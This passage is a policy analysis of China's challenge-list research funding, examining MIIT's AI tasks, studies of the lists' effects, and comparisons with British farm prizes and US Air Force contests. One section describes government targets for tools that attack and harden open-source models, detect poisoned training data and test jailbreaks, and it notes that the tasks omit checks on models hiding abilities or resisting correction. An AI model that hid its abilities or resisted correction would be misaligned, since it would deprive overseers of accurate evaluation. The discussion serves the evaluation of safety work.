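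Task 10 looks much harder. It calls for a general robot model that works in at least three different bodies and completes at least 200 tasks it never trained on, with at least 95 percent success. That would have been well beyond what robot models could do in 2025. But the ministry doesn't specify which 200 tasks count, and 200 ways of picking up a block would show much less than 200 different household jobs. The humanoid robot task requires only ten kinds of activity at 90 percent success, and they don't have to be new to the robot.

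### The four *anquan* tasks

Tasks 47 to 50 all have *anquan* in their titles or descriptions. The word means both safety and security, so the tasks' targets are the best guide to what the ministry meant. Most of the targets concern people attacking AI systems. Elsewhere in the list, *anquan* means workplace safety, as in task 46, a system that monitors laboratories for chemical hazards and careless staff.

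| Task | What it is for | Main targets for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 47. Testing and protection tools | Finding weaknesses in models and hardening them | Attacks succeed at least 80% of the time on open-source models; hardening cuts the success of unknown attacks by at least 80%, with at most a 3% loss of performance; five companies use it |
| 48. Data protection platform | Preventing leaks, tampering and loss of AI data | Protects company data at every stage of its use; at least 95% accuracy in detecting poisoned data; protects data for at least three open-source models; five companies use it |
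| 49. Safety evaluation platform | Testing data, algorithms, models and whole systems | Detects at least ten types of attack; about a million high-quality test and training examples |
| 50. Network security diagnosis | Finding weaknesses in ordinary networks with a language model | Users accept more than 80% of its findings; ten companies use it |

**Task 47** is the most demanding. The developer must build a tool that breaks into open-source models at least four times out of five, then harden the models against attack methods the developer hasn't seen. The second part is a good test because known attacks are easy to block, but it only works if the tester keeps its attacks secret and finds new ones.

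If attacks succeed 80 percent of the time before hardening, cutting that rate by 80 percent leaves 16 percent. That would be a big improvement, but it may not stop a patient attacker. Someone who tries ten attacks, each with an independent 16 percent chance, will succeed at least once more than 80 percent of the time. Real attacks aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but a success rate per attempt understates the risk wherever attackers can easily try many times.

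Choosing a weakly protected model makes it easy to reach the 80 percent attack rate, and probably makes the hardening look better. The 3 percent limit on lost performance stops developers from making a model safe by making it useless, but it applies to "professional performance". A hardened model that refuses many harmless questions could stay within the limit if testers give it only technical exams. An attacker can also download an open-source model and retrain it to remove the protection, but the target doesn't mention this kind of attack.

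The ministry also wants the tool to test robots and AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. For these, the tool must find security problems and produce ways of fixing them, but the ministry sets no numerical targets, so one problem and one fix might be enough.

**Task 48** deals with poisoned data, which someone plants in a training set to make the model misbehave. A detector could meet the task's 95 percent accuracy target without catching anything, because poisoned examples are usually rare. In a set of a million documents with 1,000 poisoned ones, a detector that labels every document clean is 99.9 percent accurate. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds would catch 950 of the poisoned documents and wrongly flag 49,950 clean ones, so fewer than one in 50 of its warnings would be real. A better target would set a minimum share of poisoned documents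 to catch and a maximum number of false alarms.

The description of task 48 includes protecting a model's parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. This matters for safety because a thief who copies them can run the model without its owner's controls. But the task's target doesn't mention parameters. It calls for protecting companies' data at every stage of its use, and the training and inference data of at least three open-source models.

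**Task 49**, the evaluation platform, comes closest to what Western researchers usually call AI safety testing. MIIT wants the platform to generate test questions automatically and to cover jailbreaks, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules, and other attacks through prompts. The targets are numbers of attack types and examples, so meeting them wouldn't show that a model that scores well is safer. A million machine-written questions can easily repeat the same few thousand ideas. The task description doesn't mention whether a model could help someone build a weapon, hide its abilities during a test or resist correction. Task 49 is also the only one of the four tasks without a minimum number of users.

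**Task 50** uses AI to improve network security and does little to make AI itself safe. Its measure is flawed because a tool can get most of its findings accepted by reporting only the clearest problems, however many others it misses.

#### What changed since 2023, and what is missing

The 2023 list had one task on AI safety and one on using AI for network security. The safety task was for "risk control software" and covered bias, illegal content and ethics as well as attacks. By 2025 it was supposed to produce three test datasets, at least ten methods of detecting or defending against data risks, and trials on five products. The 2025 tasks are more technical and have better numerical targets, but the targets no longer cover harmful content or bias.

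The number of safety tasks rose from one to three, but their share of the list fell from 8 to 6 percent. The 2025 list also covers factories and medicines, so the two lists aren't strictly comparable. Local lists don't make up for the smaller share. Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission posted a general AI list in April 2025 with five fields, including robots, science and brain-inspired computing. None of the fields is on safety, although the science field includes "trustworthy and explainable" models.

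No task in the November 2025 list covers checking how anyone uses compute. Task 4 is a platform for sharing compute between data centres. It has to pool at least 10 exaflops of public capacity and schedule work across five centres, two operators and three types of hardware. The platform's operators would have some of the information needed for such checks, because they would know which jobs they sent where. But the ministry doesn't ask them to check what the jobs were or to prove anything to an outsider.

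The 2023 chip task came closer to AI verification. It required the chip to support "trusted computing, privacy computing or federated learning" to improve hardware-based security. Inspectors could build on trusted computing, which generally means hardware that can prove which software a machine is running. But a chip could meet this requirement by supporting only federated learning, a way of training on data that stays with its owners. The 2025 chip task has no security requirement.

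Firms have some reason to build the tools in tasks 47 and 49 even without the list. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of AI services that could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment, which creates paying customers for testing tools. The market is therefore probably strongest for testing that regulators already require and weakest for the risks that the list leaves out.

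### The July 2026 round

MIIT and six other bodies, including the central bank, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the emergency management ministry, issued a joint notice for the 2026 round, dated 24 July. The four AI topics are foundations, applications, products and equipment, and common basic support. The topic on computing power is listed under communications, and humanoid robots are under future industries. Applicants had four weeks to apply, until 21 August.

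The departments asked sponsors not to judge projects only by a firm's size, patent count or staff titles. They repeated the slogan that heroes need no pedigree, which is close to Xi's original idea. But applicants still needed a good base of earlier research in the field and the staff and equipment for the task.

Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, reported some of the targets for 2028. One is a robot model that combines at least four kinds of input, such as vision, language and touch, and recognises its surroundings with at least 96 percent accuracy. Another is a complete set of development tools for a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will change and, in this case, runs on a device instead of in a data centre. Xinhua reported no performance figure for the world model.

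Neither the notice nor Xinhua gives a count of safety tasks, so it isn't clear whether the number grew. The nomination limits did change. In 2025 a province had 50 nominations for the whole AI list, so safety projects competed for places with steelmaking models and robots. In 2026 each province can normally nominate up to 20 projects per topic, and "common basic support", the heading that held all four *anquan* tasks in 2025, is now its own topic. If the ministry kept the safety tasks under that heading, a province no longer has to give up a robot project to nominate a safety project.

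### Who won, and what the lists can take credit for

The clearest results are in medicine. MIIT and the national drug regulator run separate lists for AI medical devices, and *人工智能医疗器械创新任务揭榜优胜单位名单* names the winners from one of them. It lists at least 14 winners for diagnostic aids, including Infervision, for software that looks for blood clots in lung scans, and United Imaging Intelligence, for a project on scans of the arteries of the head and neck. The list gives each project's name and lead organisation but no test scores.

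Unlike the others, these lists have an acceptance test with real consequences, because companies need the drug regulator's approval to sell such software in any case. This also suggests that many winners would have finished their products without the list. In their notice for the 2025 medical round, the ministry and the regulator required decision-support products to be "basically finalised" before their makers applied.

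Winners and test results for the general AI lists are much harder to find. A year after nominations closed for the November 2025 list, the ministry appears not to have published a shortlist. If it announced one this month, the two-year limit would give shortlisted organizations until December 2028 to meet targets set for 2027.

By late 2026 the strongest models with public weights are Chinese, and they trail the best closed American models by some months. That arguably meets the 2023 list's target of a language model at "world advanced level". But a hedge fund founded DeepSeek in July 2023, a month before MIIT issued that list, and paid for its early work. 赛迪智库 (2026), a think tank under MIIT, attributes the industry's rapid growth in 2025 to models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and to the government's wider "AI+" campaign. It puts the core industry at more than 900 billion yuan and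 5,300 companies by September 2025.

The ministry's own programmes also overlap. Task 8 of the November 2025 list is for a shared space where companies pool data and train models together. In April 2026 MIIT and the National Data Administration started a campaign in 20 industries that includes building the same kind of space, under the same name (*两部门发文实施2026年“模数共振”行动*, 2026). If such a space produces ten applications by 2027, as task 8 requires, they could be credited to either programme.

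## What studies of China's challenge lists have measured

Chinese scholars have written a good deal about *jiebang guashuai* since 2020, mostly about how officials organise the lists. Two studies estimate the lists' effect on innovation. Both report gains, but neither follows the organisations that took on tasks. The other studies draw on questionnaires, interviews and official documents.

### Mentions in policy documents

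Zhuo and Chen (2024) asked whether challenge lists make China more self-reliant in technology. They measured the spread of the lists by analysing the text of more than 150,000 policy documents from 2006 to 2020. They found that using the lists raised innovation capability and total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In their account, posting tasks attracts skilled people and money, open applications make research more efficient, and acceptance of the results helps small specialised firms grow. The gains depended on strong basic research.

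The dates make the causal claim hard to accept. After Xi's 2016 speech, Guizhou posted the first provincial list in 2017, and only a few other provinces followed before 2020, when the mechanism became national policy. So there were no lists to measure in the first ten of the fifteen years. Many projects also run for two or three years, so even a list from 2019 would have produced few results by the end of 2020.

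Counts of policy documents that mention challenge lists can also overstate how much the lists are used. In May 2023, Zhejiang's science department endorsed lists that companies would help to pay for, but the province had tried this only once, in November 2021, and hasn't repeated it. A count would show growing use of a tool that officials had stopped using. Provinces whose officials write a lot about new ways of funding research probably also spend more on research in other ways, so a measure based on policy text can easily include the effect of that spending.

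The finding about basic research is more believable because it fits the other study's results. If lists work mainly where good laboratories already exist, a government can use them to direct existing research capacity but not to create it.

### Joint patents at stock-market companies

Yang and Gong (2026), in *Will the "Enlisting and Leading" System Improve Enterprise Innovation Performance?*, have the best data so far. They collected provincial lists by hand and matched the technologies in them to industries. Their sample has 30,250 yearly observations of non-financial companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2013 to 2023. A company counts as treated once its province has started using lists, if the lists cover its industry. They use difference-in-differences, which compares how treated companies changed with how the others changed over the same years.

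The outcome is the number of patents that a company receives jointly with another organisation in the following year. Because many of these counts are zero, one is added to each before taking the logarithm. In listed industries this measure rose by about 4 percent. The change is small for most companies, since more than half of the observations have no joint patents. A company that would otherwise have received one joint patent a year would get about 1.09.

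The study's checks give some support to a causal reading. Treated and untreated companies followed similar paths before the lists began, and when the treatment was assigned at random 500 times, the estimated effects clustered around zero. But the size of the effect varies a lot with the companies and years included. The estimate falls to 3 percent when the sample starts in 2017 and rises to almost 15 percent when the comparison is limited to closely matched companies.

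A bigger problem is that companies count as "treated" even if they never took on a task or applied for one. About 35 percent of the observations are treated, far more than could have come from companies working on provincial tasks. If one in twenty treated companies had taken a task and the lists had done nothing for the rest, the measure would have had to more than double for the companies with tasks to produce the 4 percent average.

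Yang and Gong argue that a list also affects companies that never apply, because it shows where the government expects demand and puts pressure on rivals. If so, the lists are steering whole industries, as their sponsors want. But the same pattern would appear if provinces listed industries that were about to do well anyway, or that other policies began to support at the same time. Most provinces adopted lists around the start of the 2021 to 2025 five-year plan, which brought much other support. Yang and Gong's regression removes whatever affected all companies in a given year, but not what affected a single industry, such as a boom in batteries.

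Two of their other results suggest the same thing. Productivity in listed industries rose by roughly 2.7 percent even at companies with no joint patents, so something besides joint invention was helping them. Government subsidies to treated companies didn't rise, although their loans and share capital did. The authors see this as public money drawing in private money, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that most of these companies never received anything from a list.

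The number of joint patents can also rise without any extra invention. Many lists encourage or require applicants to work with partners, so a company may patent with a university something it would otherwise have invented alone. Total patents would have been a better test, but the study's alternative measure also counts only joint patents, using applications instead of grants.

The effect also differs between groups of companies:

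| Group | All joint patents | Joint invention patents |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +4.3% | +4.5% |
| Industries with many patent lawsuits | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Industries with few patent lawsuits | +6.2% | +4.1% |
| Provinces with many universities | +7.1% | +5.4% |
| Provinces with few universities | No clear effect | +3.0%, weak evidence |
| High public spending on science | No clear effect | No clear effect |
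| Low public spending on science | +8.1% | +7.4% |

(The percentages are changes in the number of patents plus one. China examines invention patents more strictly than other kinds.)

The group of industries with many lawsuits matters most for AI because it includes electronics and software, along with medicines and machinery. Yang and Gong suggest that companies in these industries fear leaking secrets to partners. Electronics and software companies may also have already had strong commercial reasons to invent, so that a list added little. The gap between the two groups is uncertain for invention patents, where the difference between the estimates, 2.6 and 4.1 percent, is well within the margin of error. For all joint patents, the gap is too large to attribute so easily to chance.

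Lists also seem to have the largest effect where the government spends least on science, and the paper concludes that they make up for weak public support. Adding a list may therefore change very little in a rich province that already funds research heavily.

### Who sets the tasks and who takes them

*The Characteristics and Matching of "List" and "Leader" in the "Enlisting and Leading"* (Zeng, Huang and Yan, 2023) examines 1,217 tasks and 252 of the organisations that took them, across 23 provinces. Governments and companies set most of the tasks. The organisations that took them were mainly young small and medium-sized companies, leading universities and long-established research institutes, and most already had a strong record of innovation. Their skills generally matched the tasks well, but the pairings spanned a narrow geographic range.

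The young companies are a point in the lists' favour, since supporters wanted to open research funding to newcomers. But the strong records of the organisations that took on the challenges show only that officials picked organisations that were already capable, and these are the most likely to have done the work without help.

Rules partly explain the narrow geography. One Chongqing list, *重庆市科技攻关“揭榜挂帅”项目榜单*, requires applicants for the city science bureau's tasks to team up with a local organisation, although tasks from companies such as the carmaker Changan are open to anyone. Wenzhou's 2024 call for research projects accepts only organisations in the city. Local officials are accountable for local growth, so they have little reason to pay a team in another province, even if it is the best one.

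Yang and Gong's results suggest that having few outsiders take tasks is a drawback. The total number of joint patents rose by about 6 percent where more outsiders took tasks, but there was no clear effect where few did. Invention patents rose by similar amounts in both groups, so outsiders may add more to the number of patents than to their quality.

### Questionnaires about success

Several researchers have asked people how well the projects went. Wang and Yi (2024) used 214 questionnaires to look for the factors that make major projects effective. They analysed the answers with optimal scaling regression, which turns answers such as "low" or "high" into numbers before looking for patterns. Higher risk was associated with lower effectiveness, and the way organisations took on tasks also made a difference. The amount of funding had no significant effect.

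Money may still matter. In the entry model set out earlier, a reward affects whether a firm starts a project but not its chance of success afterwards. A survey of existing projects can't detect that effect because it leaves out the firms that never started one. Officials may also give more money to harder tasks, which would hide any benefit from the money. With 214 answers, a modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

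A related study from the China University of Mining and Technology analyzed 194 questionnaires using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with a good outcome. It found that seven different combinations led to high effectiveness and that no single condition was necessary. With so many combinations drawn from 194 responses, the study gives officials little guidance on what to change.

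The same national research grant paid for both of these studies and a third on risk. Two of the three came from the same university department, so their samples may overlap, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. The risk study, from Yancheng Teachers University, drew on expert interviews and site visits. It rated overall risk as medium and ranked choosing teams as the riskiest stage, followed by publicising the list, with judging and rewarding the results last.

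Rao, Yi and Li (2024) studied how the lists were working in practice through a survey, policy analysis and field visits in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. They found some technical breakthroughs and room for improvement. Their main indicators include how many policies governments had issued and how much academics had written on the subject, both of which would rise with official enthusiasm even if no project had produced anything.

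### Claimed gains and recurring complaints

Supporters of challenge lists promise that tasks will come from real industrial needs, entry will be open, payment will depend on results, and users will help judge those results. Researchers who have studied how provinces run the lists report problems with all four.

*Zhejiang's Practice of Major Science and Technology Projects Enlisting and Leading* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the centre that manages the province's research projects, is the best account of how the lists are run. It describes three methods. In the first, officials choose the best proposal, much as they would for a grant. In the second, the "horse race", two or three teams usually work on the same task and officials drop the weaker ones along the way. The third is a bounty, effectively an inducement prize, which pays only for the final result.

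Zhejiang tried the bounty in its 2022 round with three tasks: a chip for video recorders, a cloud operating system and an AI chip for cars. It offered up to 10 million yuan each for the first two and 5 million for the third, with three years to finish. Teams only had to register, but few did, and the province hasn't offered a bounty since.

This is rare direct evidence of how Chinese organisations respond to a pure prize, and the response was weak. But it is a poor test of prizes in general, because Jiang and colleagues say that bounties suit tasks that teams can solve with what they already have, at little extra cost. Developing two chips and an operating system hardly fits that description. A team competing for prizes of this size would need to expect most of its return from sales.

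Universities and institutes have further reasons to stay away. A 2022 commentary from the outlet 三思派, *“揭榜挂帅”机制给创新主体带来的挑战*, points out that payment after the work clashes with budgets that institutions set in advance. Judging people by success or failure also fits badly with the usual promotion rules.

The jointly funded list failed for a different reason. In 2021 Zhejiang posted a task worth 10.5 million yuan for a process to make magnetic powder, with the cost shared by an industrial partner whose name was kept secret. Jiang and colleagues think that leading companies lost interest because posting a task reveals their weaknesses to competitors. If that is right, the companies that best understand an industry's bottlenecks are the least willing to post them, and officials end up writing the tasks. Yang and Gong suggest publishing only the field and a few keywords, but applicants would then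 know less about what they were applying for.

In *Unveiling and Commanding Recognizing*, Ye, Tang and Yu (2024) reached similar conclusions from Guangdong's experience. They recommend that the province state its needs more clearly, change where tasks come from and how reviewers pick teams, improve the rewards and test results more strictly in the market. The call for stricter tests can be consistent with the risk study's finding that judging the results was the least risky stage. If targets are easy, a team is unlikely to fail the acceptance test, but the test is also less useful.

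Zhejiang has also narrowed who can apply. At first, only organisations that received a project without open competition needed a provincial-level research platform, such as an officially recognised laboratory. By the 2025 round, nearly every lead applicant needed one. Jiang and colleagues argue that this protects public money, but concede that it shuts out strong companies in new industries if they haven't built a platform. In Fujian province, Quanzhou's 2025 list requires lead companies to be above a minimum size and, in most cases, to spend at least 2.5 percent of their revenue on research.

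Even an open list may attract little competition. In 2021, China's Ministry of Science and Technology posted eight tasks on courts, finance and education, offering up to 176 million yuan in total, and set no conditions on applicants' age, degree or title. It planned to fund one project for most tasks. If only one team applied, the ministry would still review the proposal and could fund it.

*"Competitive Selection Mechanism" Modes for Tackling Key Technologies* (Yao, Qian and Xie, 2025) uses interviews, field surveys and policy documents to compare other arrangements that cities have tried. Jinhua runs an online platform that matches companies' problems with research teams. In Shaoxing, leading companies such as a maker of rice wine head consortia whose members must share key patents. This addresses one of the complaints, because it settles in advance who can use the results. Ningbo holds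 contests and pays afterwards. The paper explains how each city organises the work but has no common measure of what the three produced, so it can't show which model works best.

Studies don't agree much on when to use a list. In their analysis of government research funding, Wang and A (2024) recommend that when the goal is clear, governments use lists if money is plentiful and horse races, which pay several teams to do the same job, if it is limited. Jiang and colleagues recommend races for urgent tasks with an uncertain solution. Jiang and colleagues' advice makes more sense on cost, since races are expensive.

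### Why completion rates say little about additionality

Officials often judge a list by its completed projects. Inner Mongolia's science department (2024), for example, credits its lists with breakthroughs in several key fields. Jiang and colleagues cite Zhejiang's fourth place in a national ranking of regional innovation, where it overtook Shanghai in 2022. A province's ranking depends mostly on its companies, universities and tax revenue, and only slightly on its lists.

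Completion rates have a different weakness, because they depend mostly on which projects officials choose. Suppose one province funds ten projects that are almost finished, and nine succeed that would have succeeded anyway. Its completion rate is 90 percent, although its list added nothing. If another province funds ten projects that nobody would otherwise have started and three succeed, its rate is only 30 percent, even though its list added three results. Officials whose careers depend on the rate therefore have an incentive to choose projects that are almost finished.

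Some rules make this more likely. Wenzhou pays at most a quarter of a company's project costs, up to 5 million yuan, and the company's own share can include research spending from earlier in the year of application, so a company can apply with a project already under way. Without help, the firm in the earlier example goes ahead only if success is worth more than 116.7. A grant covering a quarter of its costs of 20 lowers that figure to 100. The grant changes the decision only if success is worth between 100 and 116.7. Firms above that range would go ahead anyway but would still want the grant, and they are the least likely to give up halfway.

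The completion rate also depends on whether officials count tasks or teams. During the pandemic, Zhejiang backed more than ten Covid-19 tests at once, reviewed them after three months and stopped those that were falling behind. One became the province's first antibody test to win national approval. If no other test had succeeded, the completion rate would have been 100 percent by task and under 10 percent by team. Counting by team would make stopping weak projects early look like failure, even though it was good management.

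From 2021, Zhejiang moved its whole key research programme to the list method. Projects that would once have been funded by ordinary grants now count as list projects, and the province has no ordinary key projects left to compare them with, so their results can't show what the new method added.

Comparing winners with narrow losers would be far more informative, and economists have already done this for a US Air Force programme. The records for a similar Chinese study should exist. For some tasks with only two applicants, Zhejiang puts both teams in the same room to question each other's plans before the panel chooses. The losing team in such a case is a very close match for the winner. Zeng and colleagues have already collected the names of 252 takers, but no published study appears to follow the losing teams as well.

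## Set topics against open topics: a British farm society and the US Air Force

Comparing winners with narrow losers measures how an award affects the firm that gets it, but not how a published topic affects everyone who reads the list, including inventors who never apply. To measure that, researchers need a list whose topics changed for reasons unrelated to the state of the technology, and a British farm society ran one in the 1850s and 1860s. The US Air Force later provided a different comparison when, from 2018, it ran research contests on tightly specified topics alongside contests in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use.

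### Prizes on a three-year rotation

The Royal Agricultural Society of England was a private body funded by subscriptions and gate money, so its prizes weren't government policy, but they worked much like a challenge list. A year before each annual show, the Society published a list of the machines it wanted and the cash or medal offered for each. Its engineers tested the entries rigorously, running harvesters on working farms and using a dynamometer to measure how much force each plough needed. Between 1839 and 1939 inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the judges made 1,986 awards.

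*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines whether the Society's schedule changed what people invented. The Society, like any sponsor, may have chosen fields where inventors were already busy, but a rotation it adopted for practical reasons gets around this problem. By the mid-1850s it was receiving more entries than it could test, so in 1855 it split the machinery into three groups to be tested in turn. The rotation ran from 1856 to 1872, starting with tillage and drainage, then cultivation and harvesting, then machines for preparing crops for market and food for cattle. Because the Society had fixed the order in advance, a burst of progress in threshing machines, for example, couldn't be the reason they were on the schedule.

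The researchers sorted entries and British patents into technology categories and tested whether a category had more entries and patents in the years when it carried prizes. They allowed for each category's long-run trend and anything that affected all categories in a given year. Because many patents are worthless, they also made a separate count of patents whose owners paid a £50 fee to keep them in force beyond the third year.

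In the 2011 discussion paper behind the article, Brunt and colleagues estimate that, across the whole century, doubling a category's prize money raised entries by 7 percent and adding a gold medal raised them by 53 percent. For the rotation years, they estimate that a gold medal raised entries by 144 percent.

The evidence on patents is much weaker. Over the whole century, the prizes had no detectable effect on patents. In the rotation years, an extra medal of any kind was associated with 8 percent more patents and a gold medal with 12 to 16 percent more, while doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1 percent. A gold medal was also associated with 23 percent more patents that their owners renewed, but this estimate was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the cash on offer at the same time.

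The effect appears only in the rotation years, which is odd. If the Society had favoured busy fields in the other years, when it was free to choose, the estimates for those years should be too high, but they are close to zero. Longer notice may have helped inventors during the rotation. The Society may also have put its prizes on machines that lagged behind in the other years.

Long notice could inflate the apparent effect of prizes, because inventors who knew when their category's turn was coming could save up inventions for it. Suppose a category would produce 100 patents every year without prizes. If inventors hold back five in each of the two off years and file them in the prize year, the counts become 95, 95 and 110. The prize year then has 16 percent more patents than each of the others, which matches the highest estimate for gold medals, although nobody has invented anything extra.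 Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that some inventors may have done this. They also can't rule out that exhibitors patented more because they feared that rivals at the show would copy them.

The Society disliked the rotation. The fixed timetable makes these years useful to economists, but it stopped the Society from responding to what inventors were doing. A complaint in its journal in 1868 said the Society shouldn't have to wait two years to announce an improvement because it wasn't that machine's turn. By the 1870s the Society thought progress had stalled in some categories, partly because of the rotation, and it went back to choosing targets.

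### Who moved, and what they came for

Brunt and colleagues found little sign that inventors followed the prizes from one field to another, as a government that wants to steer technology would hope. Of the 705 people who entered competitions between 1856 and 1872, 454 entered more than once, and 95 of those changed category. Prizes in a category didn't measurably raise the odds that someone would switch. The researchers consider this a good result, because it suggests that the extra patents didn't displace invention in other farm machinery. But it means that any extra work came from people already in the favoured field or from newcomers. The estimates are also imprecise enough that gold medals could have doubled the odds of switching.

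During the rotation years, people who never entered a competition also patented about 20 percent more when the Society offered a gold medal in their field. Brunt and colleagues think inventors learned from the schedule what farmers needed. Yang and Gong made a similar argument about Chinese companies that never applied for a task. If they are right, a published list can steer people who have no interest in the prize, though it would be surprising if it influenced them as much as it influenced competitors.

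The inventors who did compete can't have come mainly for the cash. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of a single winning machine, and the makers said in 1848 that even winners didn't recover their expenses. Doubling the number of cash prizes in a category brought 23 percent more entries, but larger prizes brought slightly fewer. Winning was good advertising, since the shows drew about 105,000 visitors on average, many of them presumably farmers who might buy. In the entry model, the Society's approval raised the private value of success, b, by more than the prize was worth.

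Brunt and colleagues conclude that medals did more than money, but the evidence for this is limited. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the years they studied, at least five of them after the rotation ended, and it tended to offer cash in the same categories. When they allow for the cash, the estimated effect of a gold medal on entries falls from 144 percent to about 11 percent, which they can't distinguish from zero. The effect stays at nearly 90 percent in another version of the calculation, which uses the previous year's entries and attendance instead of a separate allowance for each year. Gold medals probably did attract entrants, but it's unclear how many would have come for the cash alone. A medal may not attract entrants as strongly for a sponsor without the Society's crowds.

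### Khan's case against prize lists

The economic historian Zorina Khan has a much lower opinion of prizes. In *Inventing Prizes*, a survey of British, French and American records, Khan (2015) argues that supporters rely on a few famous stories that often turn out to be wrong. Her strongest evidence against published lists comes from another body, the Royal Society of Arts in London. From 1754 it published annual lists of inventions and activities it would reward, and by 1782 it had proposed nearly 6,000 prizes. It awarded only about a third of them (Khan 2017, *Prestige and Profit*), and inventors ignored most of the rest. In 1777, for example, the society offered a gold medal for a way to measure the sweetness of sugary substances, and nobody ever tried to win it.

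Naming a topic clearly doesn't guarantee that anyone will work on it. Some rewards were probably too small to attract entrants under the entry model, and some problems may have been insoluble or dull. Prizes that are never paid may also do lasting harm. Khan argues that when a sponsor refuses to pay someone who has met the conditions, later inventors expect less from its next offer. Her example is Nicolas Leblanc, who found a way to make soda from salt in response to a French prize and never received it.

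The Royal Society of Arts also made the mistake of refusing to reward patented inventions, so anyone with a valuable idea had good reason to take out a patent and ignore the list. Samuel Clegg patented an important gas meter in 1815, and the gold medal went to someone else for a small improvement on it. The farm society let inventors hold a patent and still win a prize, and 22 percent of its winning machines had patents. It announced £17,900 in prizes and paid out about £13,300 in cash, although the amount paid may include awards that weren't on the schedule. Much of Khan's evidence is therefore about a badly designed list.

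Samuel Sidney spent ten years studying prizes and concluded in 1862, midway through the Royal Agricultural Society's rotation of topics, that they mostly produced machines "no better than toys". He thought that even the Society had failed to produce any truly significant invention. Brunt and colleagues partly answer him by showing that nearly two-thirds of the important agricultural inventions later listed by the economist Jacob Schmookler appear among the Society's entries. The competitions therefore attracted important machines, but those machines may have been invented for other reasons. Sidney's main point was that growing markets gave inventors a stronger reason to work than any prize.

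Khan also found that fewer than 40 percent of Britain's "great inventors" received any award. An elite education doubled an inventor's chance of one, while technical training made no significant difference. Field trials leave judges less room for such favouritism. Established makers of farm machinery complained that the Society's prizes helped newcomers, and in 1855 a group of them protested against an "undue stimulus to competition".

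### The Air Force drops the topic

The Air Force's contests are part of the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which US agencies fund research by small firms. A Phase 1 award pays for a short feasibility study, and a larger Phase 2 award can pay for a prototype. The Air Force's traditional topics were very specific. One was a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. Officials worried that the same firms kept winning and that little of the work ended up in use. In May 2018 the Air Force added an open topic with no technical target. Firms had to find a possible military use for their technology and an Air Force partner who might buy it.

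Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, compared the two kinds of contest. The Air Force, where Jason Rathje worked, gave the team records that it never publishes, including the scores and the names of the losers. Evaluators score each application independently on technology, team and commercial potential, and the budget determines how many of the top scorers win. Firms just above and just below the cutoff are nearly the same, so the difference in what happens to them afterwards is a good estimate of the award's effect. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, would fail if evaluators nudged their favourites over the cutoff, but the researchers found no sign of that.

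Howell and colleagues' main sample is 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. In the accepted text of October 2024, they follow these firms until January 2023. The table gives the change in a firm's chance of each outcome, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all firms in the sample | Effect of winning an open topic | Effect of winning a specified topic |
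|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the small-business programme | About 17% | +11.4 | −8.6, not distinguishable from zero |
| Venture funding | About 9% | About +12 | No effect |
| Any patent | About 11% | +8.9 | Negative, weak evidence |
| Patent that draws on an unusually wide range of fields | About 4% | +7 | No effect |
| Another award from the small-business programme | Not given | No effect | Positive, weak evidence |

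These effects are very large for an open award of about $50,000, which funds three months' work and ends in a written report. The specified awards were three times as large and lasted nine months. If the estimate is right, the Air Force spent about $440,000 on open awards for each additional firm that went on to win a defence contract ($50,000 divided by 0.114), not counting the Phase 2 awards, which averaged about $830,000. The margins of error are wide, so the gap between the two kinds of topic matters more than the exact size of the effects.

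The money seems to have mattered little. In one round the Air Force raised the open award to $75,000, and the results didn't change. Howell and colleagues think winners could show investors that a very large customer was interested, and that firms hoped for bigger contracts later. This fits the theory of Che and colleagues, in which the follow-on contract is the main reward for invention. It also resembles the farm society's experience, where a cheap award from a respected body was worth far more to the winner than its cash value.

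### Better topics or better firms?

Open topics attracted different applicants, so they may look better only because better firms applied. Among firms new to the programme, almost 10 percent of those applying to open topics already had venture funding, compared with 2 percent of those applying to specified topics. Open applicants were also somewhat smaller and more often based near San Francisco, Boston or New York. By 2020 nearly all open applicants were new to the programme, whereas about 40 percent of applicants to the 2019 specified topics had won an Air Force award from it in the previous three years.

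Howell and colleagues found that younger and smaller firms didn't account for the results. Among 507 firms that had applied to a specified topic before applying to an open one, winning an open award still raised the chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. The effect on venture funding, however, was no longer significant after they allowed for the firms' age, size and technology, so that result may depend more on which firms applied. In the worst case they considered, hidden differences between applicants would halve the gap between open and specified topics on both contracts and venture funding.

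The most useful test for anyone writing a list compares specified topics with each other. The researchers used software to measure how alike the applications to each topic were, treating nearly identical applications as a sign that the topic had left firms little choice. Winning a looser topic led to more patents, and more widely cited ones, than winning a tight topic, and winning a tight one seems to have reduced patenting. This suggests that a sponsor can get some of the benefit of openness without giving up topics altogether. But a topic may also draw varied proposals because its field offers many possible approaches, even if officials worded it tightly.

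The US Department of Energy uses broad topics, such as solar hardware and software, in its version of the programme. An earlier study by Howell found large benefits from those awards. The two departments differ in many other ways, including how often the same firms win, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### When a government has one specific need

The case for open topics is strongest where officials don't know what is available. The Air Force wrote in its solicitation that it was looking for "unknown unknowns", and a firm with a commercial product may well see a military use that officials would not have thought to ask for. Howell and colleagues warn that an open call can also bring in many ideas of no use to the funder. They expect open topics to suit technology with many possible buyers, and the effect on defence contracts was larger among firms outside the aerospace and defence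 industry. Open topics are probably less suited to technology such as nuclear submarines, which few civilian firms work on.

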